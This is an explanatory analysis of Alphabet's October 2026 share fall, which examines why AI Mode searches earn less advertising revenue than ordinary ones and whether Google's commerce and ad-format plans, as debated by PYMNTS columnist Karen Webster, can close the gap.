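# Can Google make AI Mode pay through commerce? The question after Alphabet's October 2026 share fall

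## The October 2026 results and the fall in Alphabet's shares

AI Mode is a conversational form of Google Search that answers questions in text and takes follow-ups, while an ordinary search returns a page of links. Google opened it to all US users in May 2025, as Rijo reports in *Is AI Mode doomed?* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land. On 28 October 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that AI Mode searches earn less than ordinary ones. Its shares fell 12.6% the next day, their largest one-day fall since they began trading in 2004.

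Google has a second AI feature in Search, AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the links on an ordinary results page. They had more than 2 billion users by October 2025, according to a summary of that month's earnings call on the investor platform moomoo. In December 2025 Google began testing a way for phone users to go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode, and in July 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the two features as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). AI Mode queries are about three times the length of traditional ones, according to a figure from Pichai in Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Gemini, Google's chatbot app, is a separate product with 1 billion users.

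### How a search earns money

Google search is free for users, and advertisers pay to appear in the results through an auction held each time someone searches for something they want to sell. A shoe shop, for example, might bid on the search "running shoes" by setting the most it will pay for a click. Google ranks the competing adverts by their bids and by its own estimates of how likely the user is to click each one and how well it fits the search. A shop that bids $1 with a 4% chance of a click is worth 4 cents to Google each time its advert appears, while a shop that bids $2 with a 1% chance is worth 2 cents. The lower bidder can therefore get the better place. The shop pays only if the user clicks, and usually pays less than its maximum, because the price depends on the amount needed to stay ahead of the next advertiser.

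A click of this sort is a paid click, and the average price of one is the cost per click. Alphabet calculates that price by dividing its click-driven revenue by its number of paid clicks, according to the passages of its quarterly filing that Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, quotes. The count takes in adverts in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play as well as in Search. For Search alone the relation is simple:

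revenue per search = paid clicks per search × cost per click

In an invented example, 1,000 searches produce 40 paid clicks at $1.50 each, so Google earns $60, or 6 cents a search. Actual revenue varies widely from one search to another. A question about the height of a mountain attracts no advertisers and earns nothing, while a search for car insurance can earn several dollars from one click. People who say that AI Mode "earns less" mean that its revenue per search is lower.

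Selling advertising is a different business from selling goods. A shoe shop that buys 100 clicks at 50 cents each owes Google $50 whether four of the visitors buy shoes or none do, and the shop handles the stock, payment, delivery and refunds. A commerce business earns money only when a sale goes through. Some companies buy goods and resell them at a higher price, while others run a marketplace and keep a commission, a percentage of each sale. At a commission of 10%, four pairs of shoes at $100 each would bring the marketplace $40. The marketplace also has to care whether the price on the page is right, whether the shoes are in stock and who deals with the customer when they arrive in the wrong size, all of which an advertising company can leave to its customers.

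### The third-quarter results

Alphabet published its results for July to September 2026 after the stock market closed on 28 October. The cash flow figures below come from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). The other figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026).

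| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.58bn | +25% |
| Google Search and other | $63.35bn | +12% |
| YouTube advertising | $11.21bn | +9% |
| Google Cloud | $30.71bn | +103% |
| Operating income | $40.58bn | +30% |
| Net income | $26.47bn | −24% |
| Cash from operations | $42.29bn | −13% |
| Capital spending | $51.36bn | +114% |
| Free cash flow | −$9.07bn | from +$24.46bn |

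Some reports give the profit as $26.2bn, which is net income available to common stockholders, a slightly narrower measure. Free cash flow is the cash the business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment, which for Alphabet is now mostly data centres, servers and chips for AI.

The quarter was strong by most standards, mainly because of Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies. Cloud accounted for about $15.6bn of the roughly $25bn rise in revenue, and about four fifths of the rise in operating income. Search, which still makes up half of the company's sales, added less than $7bn in revenue.

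Growth in Search revenue had also been slowing, from 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. If growth had stayed at 17%, Search would have brought in about $2.8bn more between July and September. Yet Alphabet reported that the number of queries grew at its fastest annual pace in five years, and Pichai credited the company's AI investments for growth in both overall and commercial queries.

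Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, connected the two trends on the investor call. He said the growing volume of queries in AI Mode had affected the results because AI Mode had "lower monetization", meaning that Google makes less money from each use of it. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that this was one of several reasons, so presumably AI Mode accounts for only part of the $2.8bn.

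If Schindler is right, many AI Mode searches must be replacing ordinary ones, because extra searches alone could not have slowed revenue. Suppose that an ordinary search earns 6 cents and an AI Mode search earns 4 cents. When someone asks AI Mode a question they would never have typed into the ordinary search box, Google earns an extra 4 cents, even though the average per search falls. Google loses 2 cents when someone uses AI Mode for a search they would otherwise have made in the ordinary box.

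It is harder to tell whether revenue per search rose or fell across all of Google. It fell if queries grew by more than 12%, and rose more slowly than before if they grew by less. Query growth described as the "fastest in five years" could be above or below 12%.

### The fall on 29 October

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, closing at $283.82. Reports of the loss in market value range from $482bn to $511bn, mostly because they refer to different times of day. Bloomberg's figure of $511bn, which EconoTimes repeated, was for 9:35 am, when the shares stood at $281.37. At the closing price, the same number of shares gives a loss of about $482bn. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) gives "nearly $500 billion", which is consistent with the closing figure, rounded up. On any of these figures, it was among the largest one-day losses in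 value for any company, behind the $593bn that the chipmaker Nvidia lost on 27 January 2025.

The wider market does not explain the fall, since four out of every five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day and the index would have risen too without Alphabet. In Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), the Associated Press blamed growth below analysts' expectations and doubts about whether the company's AI spending will pay off. Some other reports cited the drop in profit, and others cited AI Mode.

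The drop in profit is the weakest of these explanations. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share where analysts had expected about $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026), but most of the shortfall came from the company's holdings in other businesses. Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.66bn on equity securities, about 70 cents a share before tax, after a gain of $10.73bn a year earlier. Accounting rules include such changes in value in profit even when the company has sold nothing. Investors know this and usually ignore them, and a paper loss of under $9bn is in any case a poor reason to cut Alphabet's market value by $482bn.

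Capital spending is a more plausible explanation for the fall. At $51.4bn, it was more than double the year-earlier figure and equal to 121% of Alphabet's operating cash flow. The company more than covered the gap by borrowing $28.7bn and selling $12.4bn of new shares, and it bought back no shares. It has also signed purchase commitments of $924.4bn and leases worth $130.5bn that have yet to start. Borrowing had become expensive too. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5.30% earlier in October, a level last seen in 2002.

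Investors, however, already knew much of this by the evening of the 28th. Free cash flow had been negative in the second quarter too, at minus $5.9bn. Alphabet kept its 2026 spending plan at $195bn to $205bn, which implies another $63bn to $73bn in the fourth quarter. Much of the fall in cash from operations came from working capital, the money tied up in things like unsold stock and unpaid bills, which absorbed $17.4bn in the quarter after releasing $3.8bn a year earlier. Over the first nine months of 2026, operating cash flow was still up 13%. The unwelcome news came from the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, who said that spending would increase significantly in 2027 and left the amount for the next earnings call.

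The slowdown in Search was the larger surprise. Search revenue is running at about $253bn a year. After three years it would reach about $406bn if it grew at 17% a year, or about $356bn at 12%, a difference of $50bn a year in the business that has historically funded the rest of Alphabet. Even if neither projection is exact, a slowdown from 17% to 12% changes what the shares are worth.

Whether the slowdown will last depends on its cause. Duane Forrester, who writes about search marketing, argued in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) that AI Mode was growing faster than its revenue, and that all but one of the reasons Google gave for the slowdown were temporary. Two academics interviewed for Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) disagreed about how bad the news was. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington said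 that people who rely on AI Overviews do not click on adverts. He saw "Google cannibalizing its own product", which he said it has to do because otherwise a competitor will. His explanation is similar to Schindler's remark about AI Mode, but Google did not blame AI Overviews. Tom Davenport of Babson College thought the market had overreacted, since Google has "always been pretty good" at finding ways to make money from new capabilities.

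History supports Davenport's view, and Search revenue still grew by 12%. But the arguments about spending and AI Mode are more closely connected than the coverage suggested. Alphabet has promised to spend enormous sums on AI over the coming years, and most of the cash comes from advertising in Search. Investors could accept heavy spending while Search grew at 17% or 19%. On 28 October they learned that Search growth had slowed, partly because of AI Mode, a product that the spending had made possible and that more people were using every month. No one can say precisely how much each of these causes contributed to the 12.6% fall in the shares. This is only an inference from the timing, but the news about Search fits the size of the fall better than the paper loss or the unchanged budget for 2026 does.

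Google has shown no sign of pulling back from AI Mode. In the week of 30 October, it extended AI Mode adverts to ten more countries. One user reported on 30 October that the AI Mode button had vanished from his search bar, but he described this as a test and still had AI Mode on his other machines. Google could earn more from AI Mode searches through better advertising or through commerce. Karen Webster, a commentator at the payments news site PYMNTS, argued on 4 November that Google's plan depends on commerce.

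AI Mode brings in less advertising revenue than the ordinary searches it replaces. Can the purchases that people make through Google fill the gap?

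## Webster's argument that Google's plan rests on commerce

Karen Webster doubts that they can. Webster (2026), in *Google’s Next Big Bet Is a Business It’s Never Won*, responded on 4 November to what Google had told investors a week earlier. Publishers and small businesses, she wrote, had been telling Google the same thing for two years. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Google's AI earns it less per search.
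2. Google's plan to fix this depends on a business model that is new to it, commerce.
3. Google has never won in commerce.
4. The plan is therefore doubtful.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a company that has repeatedly failed at something will probably fail at it again. The argument is therefore about likelihood, which fits the word "bet" in the title.

Schindler's remark on the investor call supports the first claim, although he was talking about AI Mode, while Webster meant Google's AI in general. Publishers have a slightly different complaint, which is that they lose visits when people read an AI answer and never follow the free links below it. Google loses money only if people also stop clicking on adverts.

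Webster founded PYMNTS in 2009 and is its chief executive. She is also a non-executive director of Sezzle, a lender that lets shoppers pay in instalments. She gave her reasons for doubting Google in two earlier PYMNTS columns, *Why AI Shopping Is Still Just a Smarter Search Bar* (March 2026) and *Google’s Agentic Wallet* (late May 2026). Both draw on PYMNTS's consumer surveys, one of which it carried out with Visa Acceptance Solutions, part of the card network Visa.

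These connections matter most for Webster's view of who should supply the payment details that shopping agents use. (A shopping agent is AI software that finds, compares or buys products on a shopper's behalf.) In May she argued that card networks and card-issuing banks were better placed than Google to do this because they do not sell advertising. She also wanted agents to be able to move a purchase onto instalments when that suited the shopper. Visa and Sezzle could both profit from such a system. Webster discloses the survey partnership in the column and her post at Sezzle in the biography below it, and her criticisms of Google can be checked without relying on either company.

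### The reasons she gave in March and May

Webster's March column opens with her attempt, more than a year earlier, to buy a toaster with the help of an AI assistant. She already knew which brand she wanted, but the assistant's well-documented list left it out. The assistant could not confirm the price, stock or delivery time, and it sent her to a shop she had never heard of to pay. She bought the toaster on Amazon. She has repeated the test occasionally since, and by March the answers had improved, but she still could not buy the toaster in the chat.

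Webster blamed the marketplace for this, because the AI had done the research well. Nobody had set up the retailer agreements, live stock data, or tax and returns systems that a purchase needs. She does not name the assistants she tried, so her test is better evidence about AI shopping in early 2026 than about Google.

Webster complained that after more than twenty years of attempts at commerce, Google Shopping, the company's product search service, "remains a listing service" that shows products and sends people elsewhere to buy them. She expected the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) to leave this arrangement largely in place, with Google becoming "the front door without building the back end". UCP, an open standard that Google and a group of retailers launched in January 2026, lets agents find products and place orders with merchants. The shopper may never leave Google's pages, but the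 retailer still makes the sale and keeps the customer relationship.

By May, Google had announced Universal Cart, a shopping cart that holds products from many retailers and works across Google's services. Webster thought it was an impressive set of parts but gave four reasons it might fail.

The main reason she gave was that Google had always had a stronger incentive to sell advertising space than to complete sales for shoppers, so the advertising business had absorbed each of its commerce projects. The earlier shoe shop example shows why a sensibly run company might let this happen. Google earned $50 from the shop's clicks, but would have earned only $40 in commission on the resulting sales, and might have had to deal with returns as well.

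She had made the same point earlier in the year in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Faces the AI Innovator's Dilemma*, which takes its title from a 1997 book by Clayton Christensen. Christensen argued that well-run companies lose to new technologies because they do what seems rational: they listen to their best customers and protect their most profitable products. Webster's example is Smith Corona, which reportedly had half of the typewriter market in the late 1980s and kept improving typewriters while people bought computers. She wrote that Google faces the same dilemma "in real time". By the end of the column she was less sure of the comparison, because Google had invested early and heavily in the AI that now threatens its adverts, while Smith Corona had done nothing comparable with computers.

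The second reason Webster gave in May was that Google does not control delivery or returns, while Amazon handles a purchase from the first search to the refund. This distinguishes Google from Amazon more than from the AI companies, as her own March column shows. By then OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had withdrawn its built-in checkout, and she described it as a service that sends people elsewhere to buy, "exactly what Google has always been".

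She also argued that people were taking their product research to other AI services, especially ChatGPT. Universal Cart relies on Google Search to bring in shoppers, so if they start somewhere else, "the cart will have no one to fill it". Her evidence was PYMNTS's surveys, in which many people said they had given up their old ways of finding products. Xinhua reported that search queries grew over the following months, which is evidence against this. Both findings can be true, because some people may leave while those who remain search more. But a widespread move away from Google Search should have reduced the number of queries by October, and it did not.

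Finally, Webster pointed out that with iOS 26, the iPhone's software, Apple extended its card-filling feature to every app, including Google's Chrome browser. Google hoped to reach iPhone owners through Chrome, which can fill in a payment form with a card stored in Google Wallet. Those owners may now first see an offer to use the card stored with Apple. Google has since responded by making Google Wallet available on iPhones in the US and letting Gemini shop within a budget, according to PYMNTS's *Google Brings Its Wallet to the iPhone* (2026), published on 23 November.

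Of the four reasons, the stored card probably matters least to AI Mode's revenue. A shop owes Google the same amount for a click whichever card the customer uses, and the same would be true of a commission on the sale. Without the stored card, Google would lose some information about the purchase and some of the convenience that brings people back, but losing the shopper to another service would cost it far more.

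### The accountability gap

Webster's most original point in May concerned what happens after an agent's purchase goes wrong. She called it the accountability gap.

Suppose a woman asks Gemini for a reading lamp under $100. The agent picks one at $90 from a small retailer, adds it to Universal Cart, chooses which of her cards to use and pays through Google Pay. The lamp arrives with a cracked base. Although Google chose the lamp and made the payment, the retailer is the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale, including tax, refunds and disputes. She may never have heard of this retailer, but she has to ask it for a refund and, if it refuses, dispute the charge with the bank that issued her card. The agent controls neither process. If she had bought the lamp from Amazon through Alexa, Amazon's assistant, she would have complained to Amazon, which could have refunded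 her itself.

Webster expects the problem to grow as agents become more independent. The more decisions people leave to Gemini, the more they will blame it for the results, and Google "has no mechanism to make those outcomes right".

A cracked lamp is a fairly mild case, because people who find a shop through Google today also have to take their complaints to the shop, and most of them understand this. The problem is worse when the agent makes the mistake. Webster mentions a shopper who receives a size 42 instead of a 24. If the retailer sent the wrong size, it should fix the mistake. But if the agent ordered the wrong size, the retailer delivered what was ordered, and the bank sees a payment that the customer had allowed the agent to make. Neither the retailer nor the bank is clearly at fault, and the shopper has good reason to think that Google should pay.

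Google could close much of the accountability gap by promising to refund orders that go wrong when nobody else will. To use invented numbers, if one order in a hundred needed such a refund, the promise would cost Google an average of 90 cents on a $90 order. At a 5% commission, Google would earn $4.50 on that order, so the promise would take a fifth of its income from the sale. Fraud would add to the cost. On these numbers, the gap seems to be an expense that Google has so far left to others but could take on if the sales were worth having.

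Webster (2026) returned to the subject on 30 September in *As AI Assistants Fight Over Shoppers, Infrastructure Gets Paid Either Way*. She suggested that the best business in AI shopping may be making sure that orders are paid for, delivered and put right when something goes wrong. She compared this business to the shipping container, which cut the cost of loading a ship from about $5.86 a ton to 16 cents. If she is right, Google has left the most valuable part of the work to its partners.

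### Does past failure predict failure?

Webster counts Universal Cart and the wallet behind it as Google's fifth attempt, after a series of payment products that began in 2011. If the earlier four all failed because of advertising, as she says, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones. They would also be a poor guide to what happens once advertising pays less, because the cause of those failures would have weakened.

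Advertising does pay less in AI Mode. Suppose that people who shop for shoes there click on the shop's adverts 60 times instead of 100 but still buy four pairs. At 50 cents a click, the adverts would bring Google $30 instead of $50, while a 10% commission would still bring $40. Commerce would then earn Google more than advertising, even though Google's priorities hadn't changed.

This does not refute her argument, because Google is still mostly an advertising company. Ordinary searches still earn well, and the retailers that would pay a commission in AI Mode often also buy adverts in Search. A shop that gets customers through Universal Cart might cut its advertising budget to pay the commission. The managers responsible for that budget would have the same reason to resist as before.

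Google's earlier wallets depended on Android phones. Android has roughly 100 million US users, who tend to spend less than Apple's 155 million, according to the May column. Chrome reaches both groups, so this cause of the earlier failures has changed too. Google still doesn't handle delivery or returns. Webster acknowledged some of the improvement in May, writing that Google "certainly has a better script" this time. Google's record justifies caution about a fifth attempt, but it is weaker evidence that the attempt will fail than the number of past failures suggests.

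### What would count as winning?

Webster sets a high standard for success in commerce. In her column on the innovator's dilemma, she wrote that a true commerce platform would have to govern transactions, manage disputes, handle returns and accept responsibility for outcomes. It would earn its money from transaction fees, merchant software and financial services, at lower margins than advertising. Google has never met that standard, and with UCP it is hardly trying to, because the retailer remains responsible for the sale.

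Making up AI Mode's lost revenue requires much less. In the earlier example, an AI Mode search earned 2 cents less than an ordinary one, or $20 less per 1,000 searches. A 5% commission on $400 of purchases would make up that $20. Google could earn that without owning a warehouse or taking significant market share from Amazon.

Webster's argument therefore uses "commerce" to mean both running a marketplace, which Google has never succeeded at, and earning some additional income from purchases, which is all its plan needs. Google's failure at the first, harder task does not show that it will fail at the second. That failure would still be relevant if shoppers refuse to buy through a company that cannot fix a bad order, which is why the accountability gap matters to her case.

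In February, Webster's *What Happens to Stores When AI Agents Do the Shopping?* described Google as a bridge that people cross on their way to a shop, "never the destination", and cited Warren Buffett's 1977 remark that the best business to own is a toll bridge. Google has profited greatly from this role. Its problem in October was that the toll is lower in AI Mode, and it could try to raise the toll without becoming the shop. Webster believed that Google wanted to become the destination, and if it does, her higher standard is the fair one.

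### Does the plan depend on commerce?

Commerce is certainly part of Google's plan. On 28 October, Google's executives described agents that shop, handle payments and complete everyday tasks (PYMNTS, *Google Pushes AI Agents Into Commerce as Spending Pressures Cash Flow*, 2026). Universal Cart had begun reaching users earlier that month, and Google placed it prominently in Search, AI Mode, Chrome and the Gemini app (Li, *Google’s Universal Cart puts a shopping cart everywhere, including Search homepage, Chrome*, 2026).

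It is harder to show that Google's plan depends on commerce. In July, *Google Cloud Rides Enterprise AI Demand to 82% Growth* (2026), from Webster's own publication, PYMNTS, credited Google with "several routes" from AI use to revenue, through search, advertising and commerce. In May, PYMNTS's *Google Wants Ads to Talk Back in AI Search* had described one of the advertising routes, new formats such as Conversational Discovery ads, with which Google hoped to make money from every turn of a conversation. According to Newsday's *Google's AI shift is causing a collective freak-out* (2026), these adverts sit inside the AI answer and may include a chat agent, so that the user never visits the advertiser's website.

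The research firm Forrester (not the search writer Duane Forrester) went further in the spring. Its report *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* (2026) argued that Google's advertising revenue had not vanished but had "moved upstream", to an earlier point in the shopper's decision. The report's main evidence was that Search revenue was still growing quickly, but growth had fallen to 12% by October, which weakens its case. The slowdown does not show that the new adverts have failed, since Google was still extending AI Mode adverts to more countries after the results.

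The difference between one route and two is large. Suppose that better advertising has a 50% chance of closing the gap and commerce a 20% chance, and that the two are independent. If Google has to rely on commerce, its plan has a 20% chance of success. If either will do, the chance is 60%:

1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6

The percentages are made up, but someone could accept everything Webster says about Google's record in commerce and still think the plan will probably work. The two routes could also each close part of the gap.

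Webster's May column gives a reason to think they are connected. She warned that Google would learn from Universal Cart what shoppers compared, rejected and finally paid, and would use this to sell adverts to competing merchants. She called the result "an advertising engine with a pay button". She meant this as a criticism, and shoppers and merchants may well object. But if she is right, the cart could raise revenue from Google's existing advertising business, even if Google never earns much from the purchases themselves. That is hard to reconcile with her claim in November that the plan depends on a new business model.

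This premise is more open to doubt than her other two. How far advertising can recover depends on why an AI Mode search earns less.

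## Why an AI Mode search earns less, and whether advertising can close the gap

Google has not published what an AI Mode search earns, or how that compares with an ordinary search. Schindler said only that AI Mode earns less and that he expects this to improve. He was answering an analyst who asked why revenue was not growing faster when queries were, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*. The causes have to be inferred from Google's click figures, the design of AI Mode and the countries where Google sells adverts in it.

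### The parts of revenue per search

The number of paid clicks per search depends on three things, so the earlier formula for revenue per search has a longer version:

revenue per search = share of searches with adverts × adverts shown on each × click rate × cost per click

The click rate is the share of displayed adverts that users click. In the invented example from earlier, 1,000 ordinary searches earned $60. Suppose 200 of them showed four adverts each, and users clicked 5% of those 800 adverts. Google would get 40 clicks, worth $60 at $1.50 each. If the first three factors were each an eighth lower in AI Mode, revenue would fall by a third, from 6 cents a search to about 4 cents, even if advertisers paid the same per click.

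The clearest evidence that an AI Mode search earns less is the share of searches with adverts. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that AI Mode had no adverts outside the US until Google announced their expansion on 28 October. By then it had more than a billion monthly users worldwide. If someone in London asked AI Mode in August for the best car insurance, Google earned nothing from advertising on the answer, while the same question in ordinary search could have earned it several pounds.

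This alone could explain much of the gap. If half of all AI Mode searches took place in the US and earned 6 cents each, the same as an ordinary search, and the rest earned nothing, the worldwide average would be 3 cents. Google has not said how AI Mode searches divide between countries, or whether Schindler's comparison was worldwide or only for the US.

The share of US AI Mode searches that show adverts is unknown, but there are reasons to expect it to be lower than for ordinary searches. A shop that bids only on the exact phrase "running shoes" will miss a person who asks what a heavy beginner with flat feet should wear on pavements. According to Pichai, one in five AI Mode searches uses voice, images or documents, and a photograph of a shoe contains no phrase to bid on. Google's software can match adverts to such searches by meaning, and a long question gives it more information about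 what the person wants. But Schindler also said that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning early research, and someone who asks how to take up running may not buy shoes for another month.

Google has not published how many adverts appear in an AI Mode answer or how often people click on them. Ehsan suggests that a long answer leaves less room for paid links than a page of results does, which seems likely. People who have just read a recommendation also have less reason to click, although those who do may be closer to buying.

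Cost per click depends mostly on the conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a purchase. Suppose the shoe shop makes $25 on each pair before advertising costs. If four in 100 visitors buy a pair, a click is worth $1 to the shop, and if only two do, it is worth 50 cents. Ehsan expects advertisers to pay less for early-research queries until Google can show that they lead to sales. This is also an inference, and the third-quarter click figures give it little support.

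### What happened to clicks and prices

Alphabet left its click figures out of the earnings release and put them in the quarterly filing, where Rijo found them.

| Change on a year earlier | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid clicks | +8% | +11% |
| Cost per click | +4% | +4% |

The two third-quarter figures multiply to 1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12, which matches the 12% growth in Search revenue. The way Alphabet calculates cost per click almost guarantees this match, but it still suggests that nearly all of Search's revenue comes from clicks. A commission on a purchase would not count as click-driven revenue, so if commerce became important, Search revenue would grow faster than these two figures imply.

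Almost all of the slowdown in growth since the first half of the year came from the number of clicks rather than their price. Paid clicks rose 11% over the first nine months but only 8% in the third quarter, so they must have grown by 12% or 13% in the first half. Cost per click grew by 4% in both periods.

This makes Google's main explanation for the slowdown less convincing as an account of the clicks. Schindler called currency the "single largest driver" of the slowdown since the second quarter. When the dollar strengthens, a click that a German shop pays for in euros brings in fewer dollars, but the number of clicks stays the same, so something else slowed the clicks. Currency should also have reduced growth in cost per click, but the table shows no sign of this. Other price rises may have hidden the effect, or the second quarter may have differed from the nine-month average.

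Two of Schindler's other explanations could have done so. Some retailers in Asia and the Pacific cut their advertising after the EU ended an exemption for low-value imports, and spending by media and entertainment companies returned to normal after the football World Cup. AI Mode was the remaining cause on his list. Ashkenazi added that Search's growth had sped up in late 2025, which made the comparison about three percentage points harder.

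Duane Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) estimates that currency accounts for one or two of the five points of growth that Search lost between the second and third quarters. He used company-wide figures because Google does not publish a currency adjustment for Search alone. If his estimate and Ashkenazi's three points can be added, AI Mode, the retailers and the World Cup together account for at most one point. One point of growth is worth about $570m a quarter.

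That calculation is rough because the causes may overlap. It also measures only how much more AI Mode held back growth in the third quarter than in the second, so the total loss is larger if AI Mode was already costing Google money by then. Still, if Google's executives described the causes accurately, AI Mode was a fairly small part of the slowdown that alarmed investors.

Forrester is more worried about the coming quarters. AI Mode was the only cause he did not think was temporary, and he expects its effect to grow each quarter because Google is promoting it. He discloses that he runs a company that measures visibility in AI answers, so he has an interest in the subject. His reasoning is sound as long as an AI Mode search still earns less, and he accepts that the problem would end if adverts in the answers caught up.

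It would help to know how fast queries grew, but Pichai gave no figure, as Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, points out. The effect of a few possible rates is easy to calculate:

| Assumed growth in queries | Paid clicks per search | Revenue per search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2% | +2% |
| 15% | −6% | −3% |
| 20% | −10% | −7% |

Paid clicks per search fell if queries grew by more than 8%, and revenue per search fell if they grew by more than 12%. Both figures are approximate, partly because Alphabet's count of paid clicks includes clicks outside Search. If each follow-up question in AI Mode also counts as a new query, someone who asks four questions before choosing a pair of shoes adds four to the total, so revenue per search could fall even if Google earned just as much per pair of shoes.

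The figures are consistent with the idea that people click less when an AI has already answered their question. If AI Mode had mainly produced many cheap clicks, the average price per click would probably have fallen. But the evidence is indirect, because AI Mode may still produce too few clicks to affect the average, and if it is taking over searches that used to produce cheap clicks, the clicks left in ordinary search will be more expensive on average.

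### Searches replaced and searches added

A lower average is harmful only if AI Mode replaces enough searches that would have earned more. The average effect of an AI Mode search is:

change in revenue = AI Mode revenue − (share replaced × ordinary revenue)

At the earlier figures of 4 cents for an AI Mode search and 6 cents for an ordinary one, Google gains 4 − (0.5 × 6) = 1 cent per AI Mode search if half of them replace ordinary searches. If 80% do, it loses 0.8 cents on each. The break-even point is two thirds, or 4 divided by 6. Where AI Mode carried no adverts, the break-even point was zero, so Google lost money whenever AI Mode replaced a search that would have earned something.

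The calculation assumes that one AI Mode search replaces one ordinary search. But AI Mode queries are longer, so one may replace several short searches. If it replaces three, Google earns 4 cents instead of 18.

Google's executives emphasise the added searches. Pichai said in April that people who use AI Mode and AI Overviews are "coming back to Search more", and in October that commercial queries had grown as well. Neither statement shows what those people would have done without AI Mode. If someone who used to search once for "best running shoes" now asks AI Mode five questions, they make four more commercial queries but still buy one pair.

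Google could find out by removing AI Mode for a random group of users and comparing revenue from that group with revenue from other users over several months. One user reported a missing AI Mode button on 30 October, which would be consistent with such an experiment, but Google has not explained it, and Rijo notes that other explanations are guesses. Google probably has a good estimate of the share replaced from earlier tests, but it has not given investors one.

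### Adverts in AI Mode

AI Mode may be earning less per search because Google has barely started selling adverts in it. Google added most of AI Mode's special advert formats only in 2026, and had sold no adverts in it abroad before the end of October. This is the best reply to Webster, who treats the lower revenue as a problem that advertising cannot solve and concludes that Google needs a new business.

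Google has introduced several formats, most of which PPC Land described in its report on the second-quarter results.

| Format | Date | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Offers | January 2026 (pilot) | A special offer from an advertiser, such as a discount |
| Highlighted Answers | May 2026 | Sponsored links, marked as such, inside a list that AI Mode has written |
| Conversational Discovery ads | May 2026 | An advert inside the AI answer, sometimes with a chat agent |
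| Multi-turn ads | October 2026 (US) | Sponsored results in the answers to follow-up questions |

Ordinary text adverts also appear in AI Mode, with extra links that Google picks to suit the conversation.

Multi-turn ads may be the most important of these, because they deal with the problem of early research. Suppose a man asks AI Mode how to start running. Few shoe shops would pay much to appear beside that answer. He then asks what shoes he needs, and finally which ones come in a wide fit for under $120. By the third question he is nearly ready to buy, and Google knows his budget, shoe width and experience. A shop might pay more for his click than for one from a stranger who typed "running shoes". Without ads on follow-up questions, Google could sell ads only beside the first answer, where they are least valuable.

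So far there is little evidence of how well the formats work. In July, Schindler reported early signs of user interest in Highlighted Answers. He also said Direct Offers was gaining momentum, and that the hotel group IHG would soon join the retailers Chewy and Gap and the cosmetics company L'Oréal in the pilot. He gave no click rates, prices or revenue for either format, so the pilot may still be very small.

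Google's statements about AI Overviews are stronger evidence, with one large limitation. On investor calls in 2025, Schindler said that searches with AI Overviews earned money at approximately the same rate as those without. By July 2026, according to PPC Land, the description had become "encouraging", which is too vague to interpret. If the earlier statement was accurate, an AI answer does not by itself ruin the advertising around it. The limitation is that an AI Overview shares the page with the usual adverts and links, which someone who ignores the summary can still click, whereas AI Mode replaces the whole page.

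The expansion abroad should bring in revenue sooner than any new format, because it puts adverts on searches that had none. The ten countries are Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom due to follow in the fourth quarter (Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). Neither list includes Japan or any member of the EU. Clicks cost much less in India, Nigeria and Pakistan than in the US, so the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia will probably matter more to revenue than their populations suggest. The cheaper clicks could also lower Google's average cost per click in the coming quarters, even as they add revenue.

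Google did not have to recruit advertisers for the new countries because existing Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns enter AI Mode automatically. (In Performance Max, Google's software decides where adverts appear.) Advertisers cannot opt out, according to *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode ads* (Rijo, 2026). Google therefore has a full set of bidders from the first day, which supports prices. But if clicks from AI Mode produce fewer sales, a shop that cannot leave AI Mode might lower its bids for the whole campaign, and Google would then earn less from ordinary searches too.

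### The precedents of phones and YouTube Shorts

Google has twice moved users to a format that earned less, and then increased what that format earned. Both cases support Davenport's view that the company is good at making money from new products.

The move to phones is the closer comparison, since it also involved search. Google's cost per click began to fall in late 2011, as people searched more on phones. Advertisers paid less for those clicks because few people completed a purchase on a small screen. Google reported that its cost per click in the third quarter of 2012 was 15% lower than a year before, and its shares fell 8% on the day of the report. Investors worried, much as they did in 2026, that usage was growing in a form that earned less.

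Google responded in 2013 by combining phone and computer advertising in a single type of campaign, which brought many more advertisers into the phone auctions. Advertisers could still keep their adverts off phones by cutting their bids there, but AI Mode does not offer that option. Phones also got larger screens, and shops built websites that worked on phones. In April 2015, Google's finance chief, Patrick Pichette, said that cost per click on Google's own sites would have been rising excluding YouTube's cheaper adverts. By that measure, prices took about three and a half years to recover.

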